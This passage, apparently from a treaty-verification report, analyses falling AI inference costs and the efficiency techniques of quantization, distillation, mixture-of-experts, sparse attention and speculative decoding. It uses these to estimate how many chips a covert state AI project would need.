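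The team also found that, in November 2025, open models were most of the best-value options for the science questions at low and middling prices, while closed models mostly had the highest scores. Among open models, dense models, which use all their weights for every token, were better value at the lowest scores but seemed to level off at around 60%. Above that, many of the best-value models were mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

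One explanation they offer is that each "expert", or section of the model, has to reach a certain size to be useful, so splitting up a small model doesn't help. Directing tokens to the right experts also adds overhead, which affects small systems most. They don't claim that the design caused the difference, because the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may also have had better training data and methods. The result still matters for the minimum size of a fleet, because a mixture-of-experts model does less arithmetic but all its weights have to fit in memory. The cheapest way for a state to get a high score could therefore be a model that needs many chips just to load.

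### New abilities get cheaper fastest

The yearly averages combine ability levels whose costs fell at very different rates. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by their score on the science questions and found that the cost fell 31x a year in the highest band and 1.7x in the lowest. They suggest that developers of the stronger models made more use of distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Competition probably also contributed. In the band from 40% to 60%, prices dropped suddenly for closed models but not for open ones.

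Epoch AI has since found the same pattern over time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises a study of the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. On average the cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13x a year, with falls of 16x to 19x a year in mathematics and 7x to 10x in games. The cost of reaching a given score fell 66% a quarter, or 75x a year, just after a model first reached it, but 32% a quarter, or 4.7x a year, two years later.

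Roodman and Bye's explanation is that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in prices comes from shrinking profit margins. The later rate of 4.7x probably reflects changes in chips more closely. The slowdown was pronounced on three of the five benchmarks, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

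If the annual rate of decline slowed steadily from 75x to 4.7x over the two years, the price of a newly reached ability would fall about 350-fold in those years and less than fivefold in the year after. A treaty that restricts an ability models have only just acquired would therefore see the price fall fastest right after signing. If the ability were several years old, the price would fall more slowly, but it would already have dropped a long way.

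The study's most striking example shows that shorter answers can account for much of the fall in cost. A reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75% on the science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year. At Luna's launch price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 pays for fewer than 70 tokens, so Luna must have answered with almost no written reasoning. Small models may now know enough science to answer at once, or Luna's training may have included these questions or very similar ones, in which case the saving would not carry over to new problems. According to Hindustan Times, the researchers think tuning to benchmarks can't explain the whole trend.

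Roodman and Bye also say that rougher evidence extends the trend back to 2021, when commercial sales began. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the study tracked costs only from 2023, and that the earlier figures are extrapolated from that trend and from outside research. The rate of 13x a year is therefore best read as covering about three years, measured on tests that developers knew well.

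### A much slower index

One recent study found a far smaller decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built the kind of price index that economists use for computers, where new products keep arriving that are better than the old ones at about the same price. The method, a hedonic index, estimates how price depends on quality and then tracks how the price of a fixed quality changes from month to month:

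> ln(price per token) = a + b × capability + (an effect for each month)

Zhu estimated one capability figure for each of 782 models from 4,605 benchmark scores, and matched the figures to 21,024 posted prices. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token at constant quality fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 2.4. The prices of models already on sale fell only 7% a year, so the decline came mostly from new models that were more capable and cost about the same. Half of the decline happened in February and September 2025, and this price did not fall at all between January and July 2026. The series ends before the price cuts of September 2026.

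Zhu's results are sensitive to seemingly technical choices. Six of the ten benchmarks that tie the capability scale together showed signs that some models had seen the questions in training. Removing them barely changed the ranking of the models but slowed the estimated decline to about 1.4x a year. The first version of the study had put the decline at 2.1x a year. Zhu later traced the difference to the last month of the data, August 2026, the only month whose prices came from a different source.

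The August version of *The Price of Intelligence* also claimed that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use was growing faster than token prices were falling. That could have helped limits on deployment last longer, but Zhu withdrew the claim in November. Of the three per-task series in the new version, one rises 0.31 a year from April 2025, another rises 0.79 from September 2025, and the third falls 0.48 from March 2026. All three intervals include zero. The series can't show how tokens per task changed over time, because Artificial Analysis counted them only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month.

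The estimates of 1.7x and 13x a year could both be right, because Zhu's index covers every model on sale, including those that are poor value, while Epoch AI looked for the cheapest route to each score. The index also measures price per token, so it misses any saving from shorter answers. Including poor-value models can't fully explain the gap, though, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability. Its price per token fell 1.6x a year for a level in the middle of the market in January 2025, and 2.3x for a level that about seven models had then reached. Several companies were already competing at both levels, so there may have been less of an early premium left to lose. Only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier appear in Zhu's per-task data, so that data can't be used to test the 13x figure.

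A treaty planner should give the index less weight than the studies of the cheapest models, because a cheating state would choose its model carefully. But the index is still useful as a warning that the price of a fixed ability can stay flat for half a year.

### Whether long reasoning keeps inference expensive

Ord has argued that the turn to reasoning models will keep running costs high. Epoch AI restated and replied to his argument in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). Developers now improve their models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Ord thinks this helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. If he is right, users pay for each improvement every time they run the model.

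He also thinks reinforcement learning itself gives poor returns. His main evidence is a pair of charts of scores on AIME problems, which OpenAI published with o1. With 100 times more inference, the score rose from about 20% to about 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the gain. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

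Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning improves results largely through longer outputs, and that the hardest new tasks are expensive at first. It doubts the 10,000x figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its charts, Ord was estimating slopes from a handful of points, and better training methods can make the curve steeper. One study that Epoch AI cites found that an improved method more than doubled the slope, though at a much smaller scale than o1.

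The larger disagreement is over how long the costs last. Ord studied models that were the best available at release, so his data could not show how cheap the same ability became later. Epoch AI's counterexample uses FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million for a similar score. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2 is more expensive per token, but that is still a decline of about 5x a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates the general trend at 5x to 10x a year.

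The newer model in this example wrote far fewer tokens. Tasks at the frontier are expensive because reasoning models write a great deal when they first reach an ability, but later models can reach it with fewer tokens. For a fleet, the threefold saving is probably the better guide. If GPT-5.2's higher price reflects a larger model that takes more chip time per token, counting tokens alone would make the saving look almost three times too big.

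Epoch AI admits that the decline might slow. There may be a size below which a model can't handle long, varied tasks however well its developers train it. Small models made by distillation also seem to be more brittle than their scores suggest.

The MIT data support both Ord's observation about the frontier and Epoch AI's reply. The cost of running the record-holding model on each of the three benchmarks rose by 3x to 18x a year, even as matching older scores got cheaper. In an extreme case from late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to set a record with o3 on a set of visual puzzles. A state that wants to keep up with the best models therefore faces growing demands on its chips. The cost trend is hard to extrapolate because it is based on five to seven record-holding models per benchmark.

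Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how fast scores would have improved if spending per run had stayed constant. Progress would have been about half as fast on the science questions, about 85% as fast in mathematics, and about 80% as fast in software repair, though the software estimate is based on very few models. They suggest that reinforcement learning improved mathematics and software repair without directly making inference more expensive, which runs against the first part of Ord's argument. A state that could afford only a fixed amount of inference would have fallen well behind on science, but not far behind on mathematics or, judging by the limited data, on software.

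## Experiments that shrink a model: quantization and distillation

Gundlach and colleagues' figure of about 3x a year for algorithms covers many techniques, but controlled experiments can isolate one. Researchers run the same model in two forms, or train a small model to do a large one's work, and measure speed and accuracy directly, so profit margins and chip rents don't affect the results. Two of these techniques, quantization and distillation, make the model smaller.

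### How rounding works

Developers have traditionally stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. Quantization rounds every weight to one of a few evenly spaced values and stores a short code for it. Four bits allow only 16 codes. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, give the basic recipe for a group of weights stored in b bits each:

> step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)
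>
> code = (weight − smallest weight) / step, rounded to the nearest whole number

To use the model, the chip multiplies each code by the step and adds the smallest weight in the group. Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.6 to 0.9. At 4 bits the step is 0.1, so a weight of 0.37 gets code 10 and is restored as 0.40.

A single extreme value makes this rounding much less accurate. If the largest weight in the group were 9.0 instead of 0.9, the step would grow to 0.64, and 0.37 would come back as 0.68. All the ordinary weights between −0.6 and 0.9 would round to one of only three values. Engineers therefore round weights in small groups, often of 128, each with its own step, so that an outlier affects only the weights in its own group. Two popular methods also limit the effect of rounding errors: GPTQ adjusts the weights to make up for them, and AWQ protects the weights that affect the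 output most. Both first run sample text through the model to determine which errors matter.

The numbers that pass through the model as it runs, called activations, are harder to round because some are up to 100 times larger than the average. Most 4-bit models therefore round only the weights and do the arithmetic in 16 bits, which limits the gain in speed. In Erdil's formula, 4-bit weights cut the memory term to a quarter and leave the arithmetic term unchanged. In the earlier H100 example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 75 requests per batch instead of 300, and beyond that point the formula gives no further gain. Rounding therefore helps most when batches are small, as they would be for a state running only a few copies.

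### The memory arithmetic

The effect on memory is easier to predict. For a model with one trillion parameters on chips with 80 GB each, counting only the weights:

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Minimum number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 25 |
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 |
| 4 | 500 GB | 7 |

Real files are somewhat larger, because each group needs its own step and developers usually leave some parts of the model unrounded. Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes 594 GB at 4 bits, according to Simon Willison's blog. That needs eight 80 GB chips, with only 46 GB to spare. *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a guide from the makers of the widely used serving program vLLM, also splits the model over eight chips.

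The earlier Kimi K2 was 1.03 TB, or about one byte per parameter, so its developer had already achieved half of the saving in the table. Going to 4 bits made the file only 1.7 times smaller, while a planner who assumed it started at 16 bits would have expected it to become four times smaller. Models are also getting larger. According to VESSL AI's *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, the newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at 4 bits would fill 18 chips. A state that wanted the newest open model would need more chips to load it at 4 bits than it needed to load Kimi K2 at 8 bits.

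The table leaves out the key-value cache (the record of the text so far), which, unlike the weights, grows with the length of each text and the number of requests:

> cache memory = 2 × requests × tokens per request × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

*KV Pareto* (2025) gives this formula without the 2, which is needed because the model stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, for each token. With the 2, the formula matches an example in *TailorKV* (2025), in which Llama 2 7B needs up to 256 GB of cache for a text of 512,000 tokens. The model's weights take only 14 GB at 16 bits. Newer designs often store less in the cache per token.

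Rounding the weights does not shrink the cache, which has to be compressed separately. In *Kitty* (2025), a 4-bit cache preserved accuracy, but existing 2-bit methods made reasoning models much less accurate. *UltraQuant* (2026) reports the largest benefits from a 4-bit cache when many agents (models that work through many steps and use software tools) have long histories and share limited memory. A covert fleet running agents could well meet these conditions.

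### Speed gained and accuracy lost

Kurtić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 at 16, 8 and 4 bits in more than 500,000 evaluations. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, averaged 86.8 on a set of standard academic tests at both 16 and 4 bits. Going from 16 to 4 bits lowered its score from 48.7 to 48.2 on a harder set and from 86.8% to 85.1% on the coding test HumanEval. The score of the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, dropped from 27.6 to 26.5 on the harder set.

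The gain in speed depended on how busy the chips were. When the 405-billion-parameter model handled one coding request at a time, the 16-bit version took 50.6 seconds on 16 H100s and the 4-bit version took 37.5 seconds on four, so chip time per request fell more than fivefold, from about 810 seconds to 150. With many requests sent at once to the same 16 chips, 4-bit weights raised throughput only about threefold. The gain was 1.55x for the 70-billion model on four H100s and 1.08x for the 8-billion model on a single older chip. Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits did better on those two smaller models, at 1.8x and 1.4x. These throughput gains are the relevant figures for a large hidden fleet running full batches, and they are well below the fourfold memory saving from 4-bit weights.

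### Long reasoning and agents

Most tests of rounding use short answers, but in a long chain of reasoning an early error can affect every later step. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) and found that rounding weights to 4 bits usually lowered accuracy by around one percentage point. At 3 bits, the smallest model lost between 11 and 17 points. Accuracy fell up to four times as much on hard competition problems as on primary-school arithmetic.

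A rounded model may write more text as well as lose accuracy. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, measured both effects on models including Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, two open models with about 4 and 30 billion parameters. They used up to 100 questions from each of six reasoning benchmarks, and a separate test in which the model used software tools over several turns. The table gives their results with GPTQ.

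| Model and test | Score at 16 / 4 / 3 bits | Extra reasoning tokens at 4 / 3 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, six reasoning benchmarks | 74.8 / 74.6 / 74.7 | 4% / 19% |
| Qwen3-4B, six reasoning benchmarks | 72.5 / 71.6 / 67.1 | 12% / 49% |
| Qwen3-30B, tool use | 55.9 / 54.1 / 47.3 | 3% / 24% |
| Qwen3-4B, tool use | 52.1 / 50.9 / 31.4 | 13% / 14% |

With so few questions, differences of a point or two mean little. But the larger model, which looked unharmed at 3 bits on the reasoning benchmarks, lost almost nine points when it had to use tools.

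The extra tokens reduce the speed gain. In the team's tests, the chip generated 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second with 4-bit weights, in batches of up to 16. A model that generates tokens 1.3 times as fast but needs 12% more of them would finish tasks only 1.16 times as fast. On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 seconds at 16, so rounding saved no time. The rounding method also matters. At 3 bits, AWQ made Qwen3-4B generate nearly four times as many tokens, and its average score fell to 45.7.

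Liu and colleagues concluded that rounded models don't write longer answers if they lose little accuracy, but saw longer outputs at very low precision. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) also reports lengths close to normal at 4 bits and longer ones at 3. Across 28 combinations of model and method, those that lost more accuracy tended to write more (a correlation of −0.73). With a good rounding method, extra writing therefore offsets only a modest part of the gain from rounding at 4 bits, but at 3 bits it can cancel the gain.

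Quantization can make an agent's tool use less reliable without measurably changing its final score. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, ran 4-bit agents on simulated customer-service tasks and found no reliable change in the final score for any of ten combinations of model and task. Gemma-4-31B, handling customer service for a phone company, succeeded in 66.7% of episodes at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Failed calls per episode rose from 1.45 to 3.64, and the agent made 29% more calls in total.

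The score held up because the benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends an episode. When the team counted only episodes with two failures or fewer, the 4-bit version fell 16.7 points behind. Nearly all its errors were of the same kinds the model made at 16 bits, but they happened more often. Reminding the agent of its available tools after each failure removed most of them and raised the 4-bit score to 71.3%. Errors rose significantly in only two of the ten combinations, this one and another where the increase was much milder.

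A state that noticed this sort of damage could fix it with few resources. Even if it didn't notice, jobs that allow retries, such as writing software, would mostly be safe. The damage may matter more in an operation inside someone else's network, where a failed command can raise an alarm.

Results for coding agents are similar, but the evidence is weaker. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models on 115 programming-contest problems, letting them run and revise their code up to five times. Rounding to 4 bits made the files about 3.4 times smaller, and no model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. But the models solved only 5% to 14% of the problems before rounding, so the test could easily miss a real loss. The largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, dropped from 13.9% to about 11%, a loss of roughly a fifth of the problems it had been solving.

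Quantization may hurt performance more on harder practical tasks. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites tests by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on tool use but 10% to 15% on real-world applications.

### How low the bits can go

Below 4 bits, results depend heavily on the model's size and whether it is retrained. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models' tool use in Polish and found that scores held fairly steady down to 3 bits and collapsed at 2. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes 2-bit models that fall into loops and run out of tokens before they answer. The effect was mild in a 32-billion-parameter model and much stronger in one with 8 billion.

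Retraining recovers part of the loss. In quantization-aware training, the developer simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. Lian and colleagues used this method to bring Qwen3-4B back to 68% at 3 bits, against 73% for the original. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 Thinking for 4 bits from the start of its final training stage. The company's *Kimi K2 Thinking* reports a "lossless" doubling of speed, by the company's own measurement, when the model is set up for fast responses. *Right On Q* (2026) describes training a rounded model on its own outputs. At 3 bits, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 came within four points of their full-precision average over nine benchmarks.

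A model's labeled bit count can also understate its size. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports on a "2-bit" version of a 30-billion-parameter model that effectively used 7.23 bits per weight because it had separate lookup tables for each expert. That version scored 50% on 40 hard mathematics problems, compared with 65% for a 4-bit version.

The extreme case is a ternary model, whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1 and so take up about 1.585 bits each in theory (log₂ 3). *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) found that converting a small existing model damaged some abilities much more than others. *Linger and Lose* (2026) tested tiny models trained on invented biographies, so that the researchers knew how many facts each had seen. Some ternary models kept only 6% of the factual capacity of an otherwise identical 16-bit model, although the usual measures showed only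 a modest loss. A better training schedule raised the capacity of the larger ternary models by 2.7x to 4.3x, so part of the loss comes from how the models are trained. These models had at most 50 million parameters, and models thousands of times larger may behave differently. The result is still relevant to any dangerous ability that depends on detailed technical knowledge.

A hidden project can get the main gain from quantization only once. If it converts a 16-bit model to 4 bits, it needs about a quarter as many chips to load the model and 1.1 to 3 times fewer to serve a heavy workload. If it downloads a model released at 4 bits, the model already includes this gain, and a planner who counted it again would underestimate how many chips the project needs.

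Even storing one bit per weight would make a 4-bit model only four times smaller, and no experiment here comes close to doing that without damage. Over a ten-year treaty, that is about 1.15x a year. Better methods may make 3 bits, and perhaps 2, safe for more kinds of work in that time, but rounding alone can't sustain the 3x a year that Gundlach and colleagues found.

### How a small model learns from a large one

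Distillation trains a separate, smaller model, the student, to reproduce the answers that a large model, the teacher, gives to many questions. Developers have used versions of this method since 2006, according to *Beyond Imitation* (2026). At first the student copied only the teacher's predictions, but more recently it has also copied the teacher's written reasoning.

*HEAL* (2026) sets out the procedure for reasoning. The developer collects the teacher's reasoning and answer to each question and throws out those that fail a quality check. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

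> loss = − (sum of ln P over the reasoning tokens) − (sum of ln P over the answer tokens)

P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the question and everything the teacher has written so far. A student trained only on the teacher's answers uses the second sum alone, so it has to go straight from question to answer. A student trained on both sums learns to write out the steps. It can then solve harder problems, but it also writes many more tokens per task, so running it in a hidden fleet saves less than its smaller size suggests.

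The distinction also affects which models can serve as teachers, because sellers of closed models often hide the reasoning, which leaves an outsider copying them with less to work with. A state that holds the teacher's weights can record everything the model produces.

The best-known example dates from early 2025, when DeepSeek released a family of small models alongside its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek made them by further training existing open models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama, on R1's outputs. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek used about 800,000 training samples for the Qwen versions and reported that the distilled models did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. Kurtić and colleagues later tested the distilled models, generating 20 answers to each question.

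| Student | Weights at 16 bits | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | Average at 16 → 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 3 GB | 30.1 | 84.7 | 35.4 | 50.0 → 46.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 14 GB | 53.2 | 93.7 | 50.5 | 65.8 → 64.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 28 GB | 66.7 | 94.7 | 59.4 | 73.6 → 72.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 64 GB | 69.8 | 95.1 | 64.1 | 76.3 → 75.9 |
| Llama 70B | 140 GB | 67.8 | 95.3 | 65.6 | 76.2 → 75.0 |

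All the Qwen students fit on a single H100, and the smaller ones fit on consumer graphics cards. The 7-billion-parameter student comes within two points of the largest on MATH-500 but trails it by 15 points on the science questions, which need more stored knowledge. Distillation and quantization also combine imperfectly, since the smallest student lost the most accuracy when the team rounded its weights to 4 bits.

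### What the students fail to inherit

A student model mostly learns what its teacher's examples cover. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested the R1 students on writing long logical formulas in a strict format, which R1's training examples probably did not cover. Every student scored below the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size. At 32 billion parameters, the student scored 50.8% and Qwen2.5 scored 69.9%, so training on R1's outputs had made the model worse at this task. The paper attributes this to the students imitating the teacher's surface style.

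This would not protect against a state with a narrow purpose, which could write questions about its task and have its hidden model answer them. This would be more of an obstacle to a state that wanted one small model for many uses.

Distillation also doesn't pass on all of the teacher's behaviour. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured how closely models' behaviour tracks how hard humans find the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for R1, 0.53 for the small models before distillation, and 0.34 for the distilled students. A student whose behaviour tracks difficulty less closely may waste tokens on easy problems, though the comparison doesn't measure this.

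A better teacher does not always produce a better student. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) reports an experiment with two teachers of almost identical accuracy, 58.98 and 58.92, one of which had learned to reason more briefly. The briefer teacher's student scored 56.88, while the other teacher's student scored 58.96. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026), however, cites evidence that small models can learn more from shorter, simpler reasoning. Both results make sense if a student learns best from steps it can follow. *Beyond Imitation* tests this directly by showing a student part of a correct solution and checking how often it can finish it.

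The teacher's ability also limits distillation. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) uses a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to correct the mistakes of students with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training data excludes any problem the teacher can't solve.

### The computing power distillation needs

Copying an existing teacher model takes little computing power by the standards of AI training. Suppose a project collects 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. A large teacher writing 100 tokens per second per chip would need about 460 chip-days to produce them, or about a month on 15 chips. Training a 32-billion-parameter student takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running it, so each pass through the data would take about 22 chip-days if an H100 reaches 40% of its peak speed. These assumptions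 are rough, and a project that discards many wrong answers would need more computing power, but even ten times as much would be far less than a conspicuous training run needs.

A distillation project may not have to run a teacher model, because anyone can download some of the existing large collections of teacher answers. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) lists Hugging Face, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent among the organisations that built such collections after R1.

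But the R1 students began as finished open models that had already learned language and general knowledge, and the estimate above leaves out that earlier training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training on the same compute budget, for students that started from nothing. Distillation gave a better model when the teacher already existed, up to a budget that grew with the size of the student. Ordinary training was better if a developer needed only one student and had to train the teacher first. A state that has stolen or hidden a strong model already has a teacher, so it can distill without the expense of training one.

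A first round of distillation could bring a large one-time gain. Replacing a trillion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter student would cut the minimum number of chips from seven (at 4 bits) to one, for the tasks the student learned well. Throughput might improve much less. Kimi K2 Thinking has a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them for each token, so a student that uses all of its 32 billion would do about as much arithmetic per token and mainly save memory.

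Distillation can also bring gains every year, because new teachers, better starting models and better training data keep making models of a given size more capable. The 3x a year for algorithms already includes this progress, so a planner should not count it again. If a treaty stopped other developers from releasing stronger models, the project could still refine its methods and data, but its students would have only the hidden model to learn from. To get a stronger teacher, it would have to steal one or train one in the kind of large run that inspectors look for.

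## Serving measurements: sparse models, software and newer chips

A project can make each token cheaper without shrinking its model. Many large models now use only a small part of their weights for each token, serving software keeps improving, and newer chips are faster. Engineers measure these gains in tokens per second per chip, the number needed for a fleet estimate.

### Mixture of experts

A language model is a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step gathers information from earlier tokens, and then a second network, which holds most of the weights, processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token uses all of this second network. A mixture-of-experts model divides it into many smaller networks called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models have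 256 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and use eight of them per token.

The arithmetic per token depends only on the active parameters, the ones a given token uses. V3 and R1 each have 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active. V4-Pro, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion, 49 billion of them active. At two operations per active parameter, V4-Pro does about 98 billion operations per token. A dense model of the same size would do 33 times as many.

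The chips must still hold every expert, because the next token may need any of them. At 4 bits per weight, V4-Pro takes 800 GB, which would fill ten H100s and leave no room for the cache. Llama 3 70B does more arithmetic per token than V4-Pro, yet at 4 bits it takes 35 GB and fits on one H100. A project could keep some experts in a server's ordinary memory, but the chips would read them much more slowly.

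Sparse models also need larger batches. Requests to a dense model share all the weights that the chip reads, but in a mixture-of-experts model, each request mostly needs different experts. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) points out that the weights the chips must read therefore grow with the batch, from 37 billion parameters towards the full 671 billion. If all experts are equally popular, the share of them that a batch of b requests uses at each step is

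> share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 8/256)^b

That is 3% for one request, 64% for 32 requests and 96% for 100. Beyond that point, the chips read nearly the whole model at every step, and only a larger batch can reduce the reading time per request. In Erdil's formula, the memory term then includes all 671 billion parameters and the arithmetic term only 37 billion. On H100s, arithmetic would take as long as reading memory at about 5,400 requests per batch, compared with about 300 for a dense model.

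Providers cope by spreading one copy of the model over many chips. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes 32 chips that share a single copy of R1, each holding and reading about 21 billion parameters. If the same chips were split into four groups of eight, they would hold four copies and read four times as many weights at each step. But every chip must send tokens to the others at each mixture-of-experts layer, which requires fast links. With small batches, some chips also get many tokens while others sit idle.

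The design therefore reduces the cost of a large fleet much more than it reduces the minimum fleet size. A state that wants to run a few copies of V4-Pro needs more than ten H100s even if it uses them very little, and it can't fill the batches that make the model cheap to run.

A smaller sparse model can still reduce the minimum hardware needed. V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, so its weights would fit on two H100s at 4 bits. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash matches OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on reasoning tests when it can generate longer outputs, but that it has less factual knowledge than V4-Pro and does worse on the hardest agent tasks.

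### Sparse attention

In standard attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so each additional token takes more computation as the text grows. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a way to skip most of these comparisons. A small component, the indexer, gives each earlier token a rough relevance score. The model then makes the full comparison only with the highest-scoring tokens, up to a limit that DeepSeek set at 2,048.

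> full comparisons in a text of L tokens: on the order of L² with standard attention, L × k with sparse attention

In a text of 128,000 tokens, the last token needs about 62 times fewer full comparisons. The total saving is much smaller, because the indexer still has to score every earlier token and the rest of the model works as before. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, says that the method reduces attention computing by 1.5x to 2x for long texts and halves the chip cost of handling 128,000 tokens. DeepSeek saw no substantial loss of quality. On one independent test with long documents, the sparse version scored four points higher than its predecessor.

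A state could add sparse attention to a model it already has. DeepSeek did so by training an existing model on another 944 billion tokens, and Z.ai needed only 20 billion. By the same rough arithmetic as for distillation, that is about 6,000 H100-days for DeepSeek and 150 for Z.ai, ignoring the extra work that long texts require. Fifteen hidden H100s could finish the smaller job in ten days.

DeepSeek's V4 models also compress the key-value cache. Some layers merge the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one, then select the most relevant merged entries. Other layers merge the entries of many more tokens at a time and use all the merged entries. Both kinds keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. For a text of one million tokens, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.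 The savings are smaller for shorter texts.

How much a covert fleet would gain from a smaller cache would depend on what it did. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has built a test called AgentX from real sessions of coding agents. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports a median input of 88,000 tokens and a median output of 413. One input in a hundred was longer than 675,000 tokens. A fleet running agents like these would probably gain a lot, while one answering short questions would gain little.

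### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding reduces how often the chips have to read the weights while generating text. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. If the draft has three tokens, each with an 80% chance of being right when the ones before it are, one pass produces an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 tokens, or about three, including one that the large model adds itself. DeepSeek builds the drafting component into its models. In one R1 set-up, Patel and colleagues found that speculative decoding cut the cost from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens, without a significant effect on accuracy. The method uses spare arithmetic capacity to avoid reading memory, so it helps less with large batches, which leave little capacity spare. A hidden fleet working through a long queue would therefore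 probably gain less than this fourfold reduction.

### What DeepSeek's own service achieved

In early 2025, DeepSeek published a day's statistics for the service that ran V3 and R1, figures that companies rarely disclose. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025), the service processed 608 billion input tokens, 56% of which it reused from a cache on disk, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second. The service ran on servers with eight H800s each. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports that each server averaged 73,700 input tokens per second, including cached ones, and 14,800 output tokens per second.

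DeepSeek used separate servers for prefill and decode, so these figures do not describe one server doing both jobs at once. Based on the daily totals, the input would have occupied about 95 servers and the output about 131. The total of about 227 is in line with the average that DeepSeek disclosed. Averaged over the whole fleet, each chip wrote about 1,070 tokens per second, compared with 1,850 for chips in the decode servers. An analyst who used the higher number would underestimate the size of a hidden fleet by more than 40%. At DeepSeek's fleet-wide rate, 10,000 copies writing 21 tokens per second each would need about 200 H800s.

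DeepSeek also calculated that it could make a profit of 545% on its costs if it charged for all its services, The Decoder reported. The costs are rent of $2 an hour for each chip, about $87,000 a day in total. If the 545% figure is right, R1's low price covered its running costs, which supports Du's argument that OpenAI's much higher price for o1 reflected market power. Someone who assumed that DeepSeek sold tokens at cost would have estimated that it used more than six times as many chips as it did.

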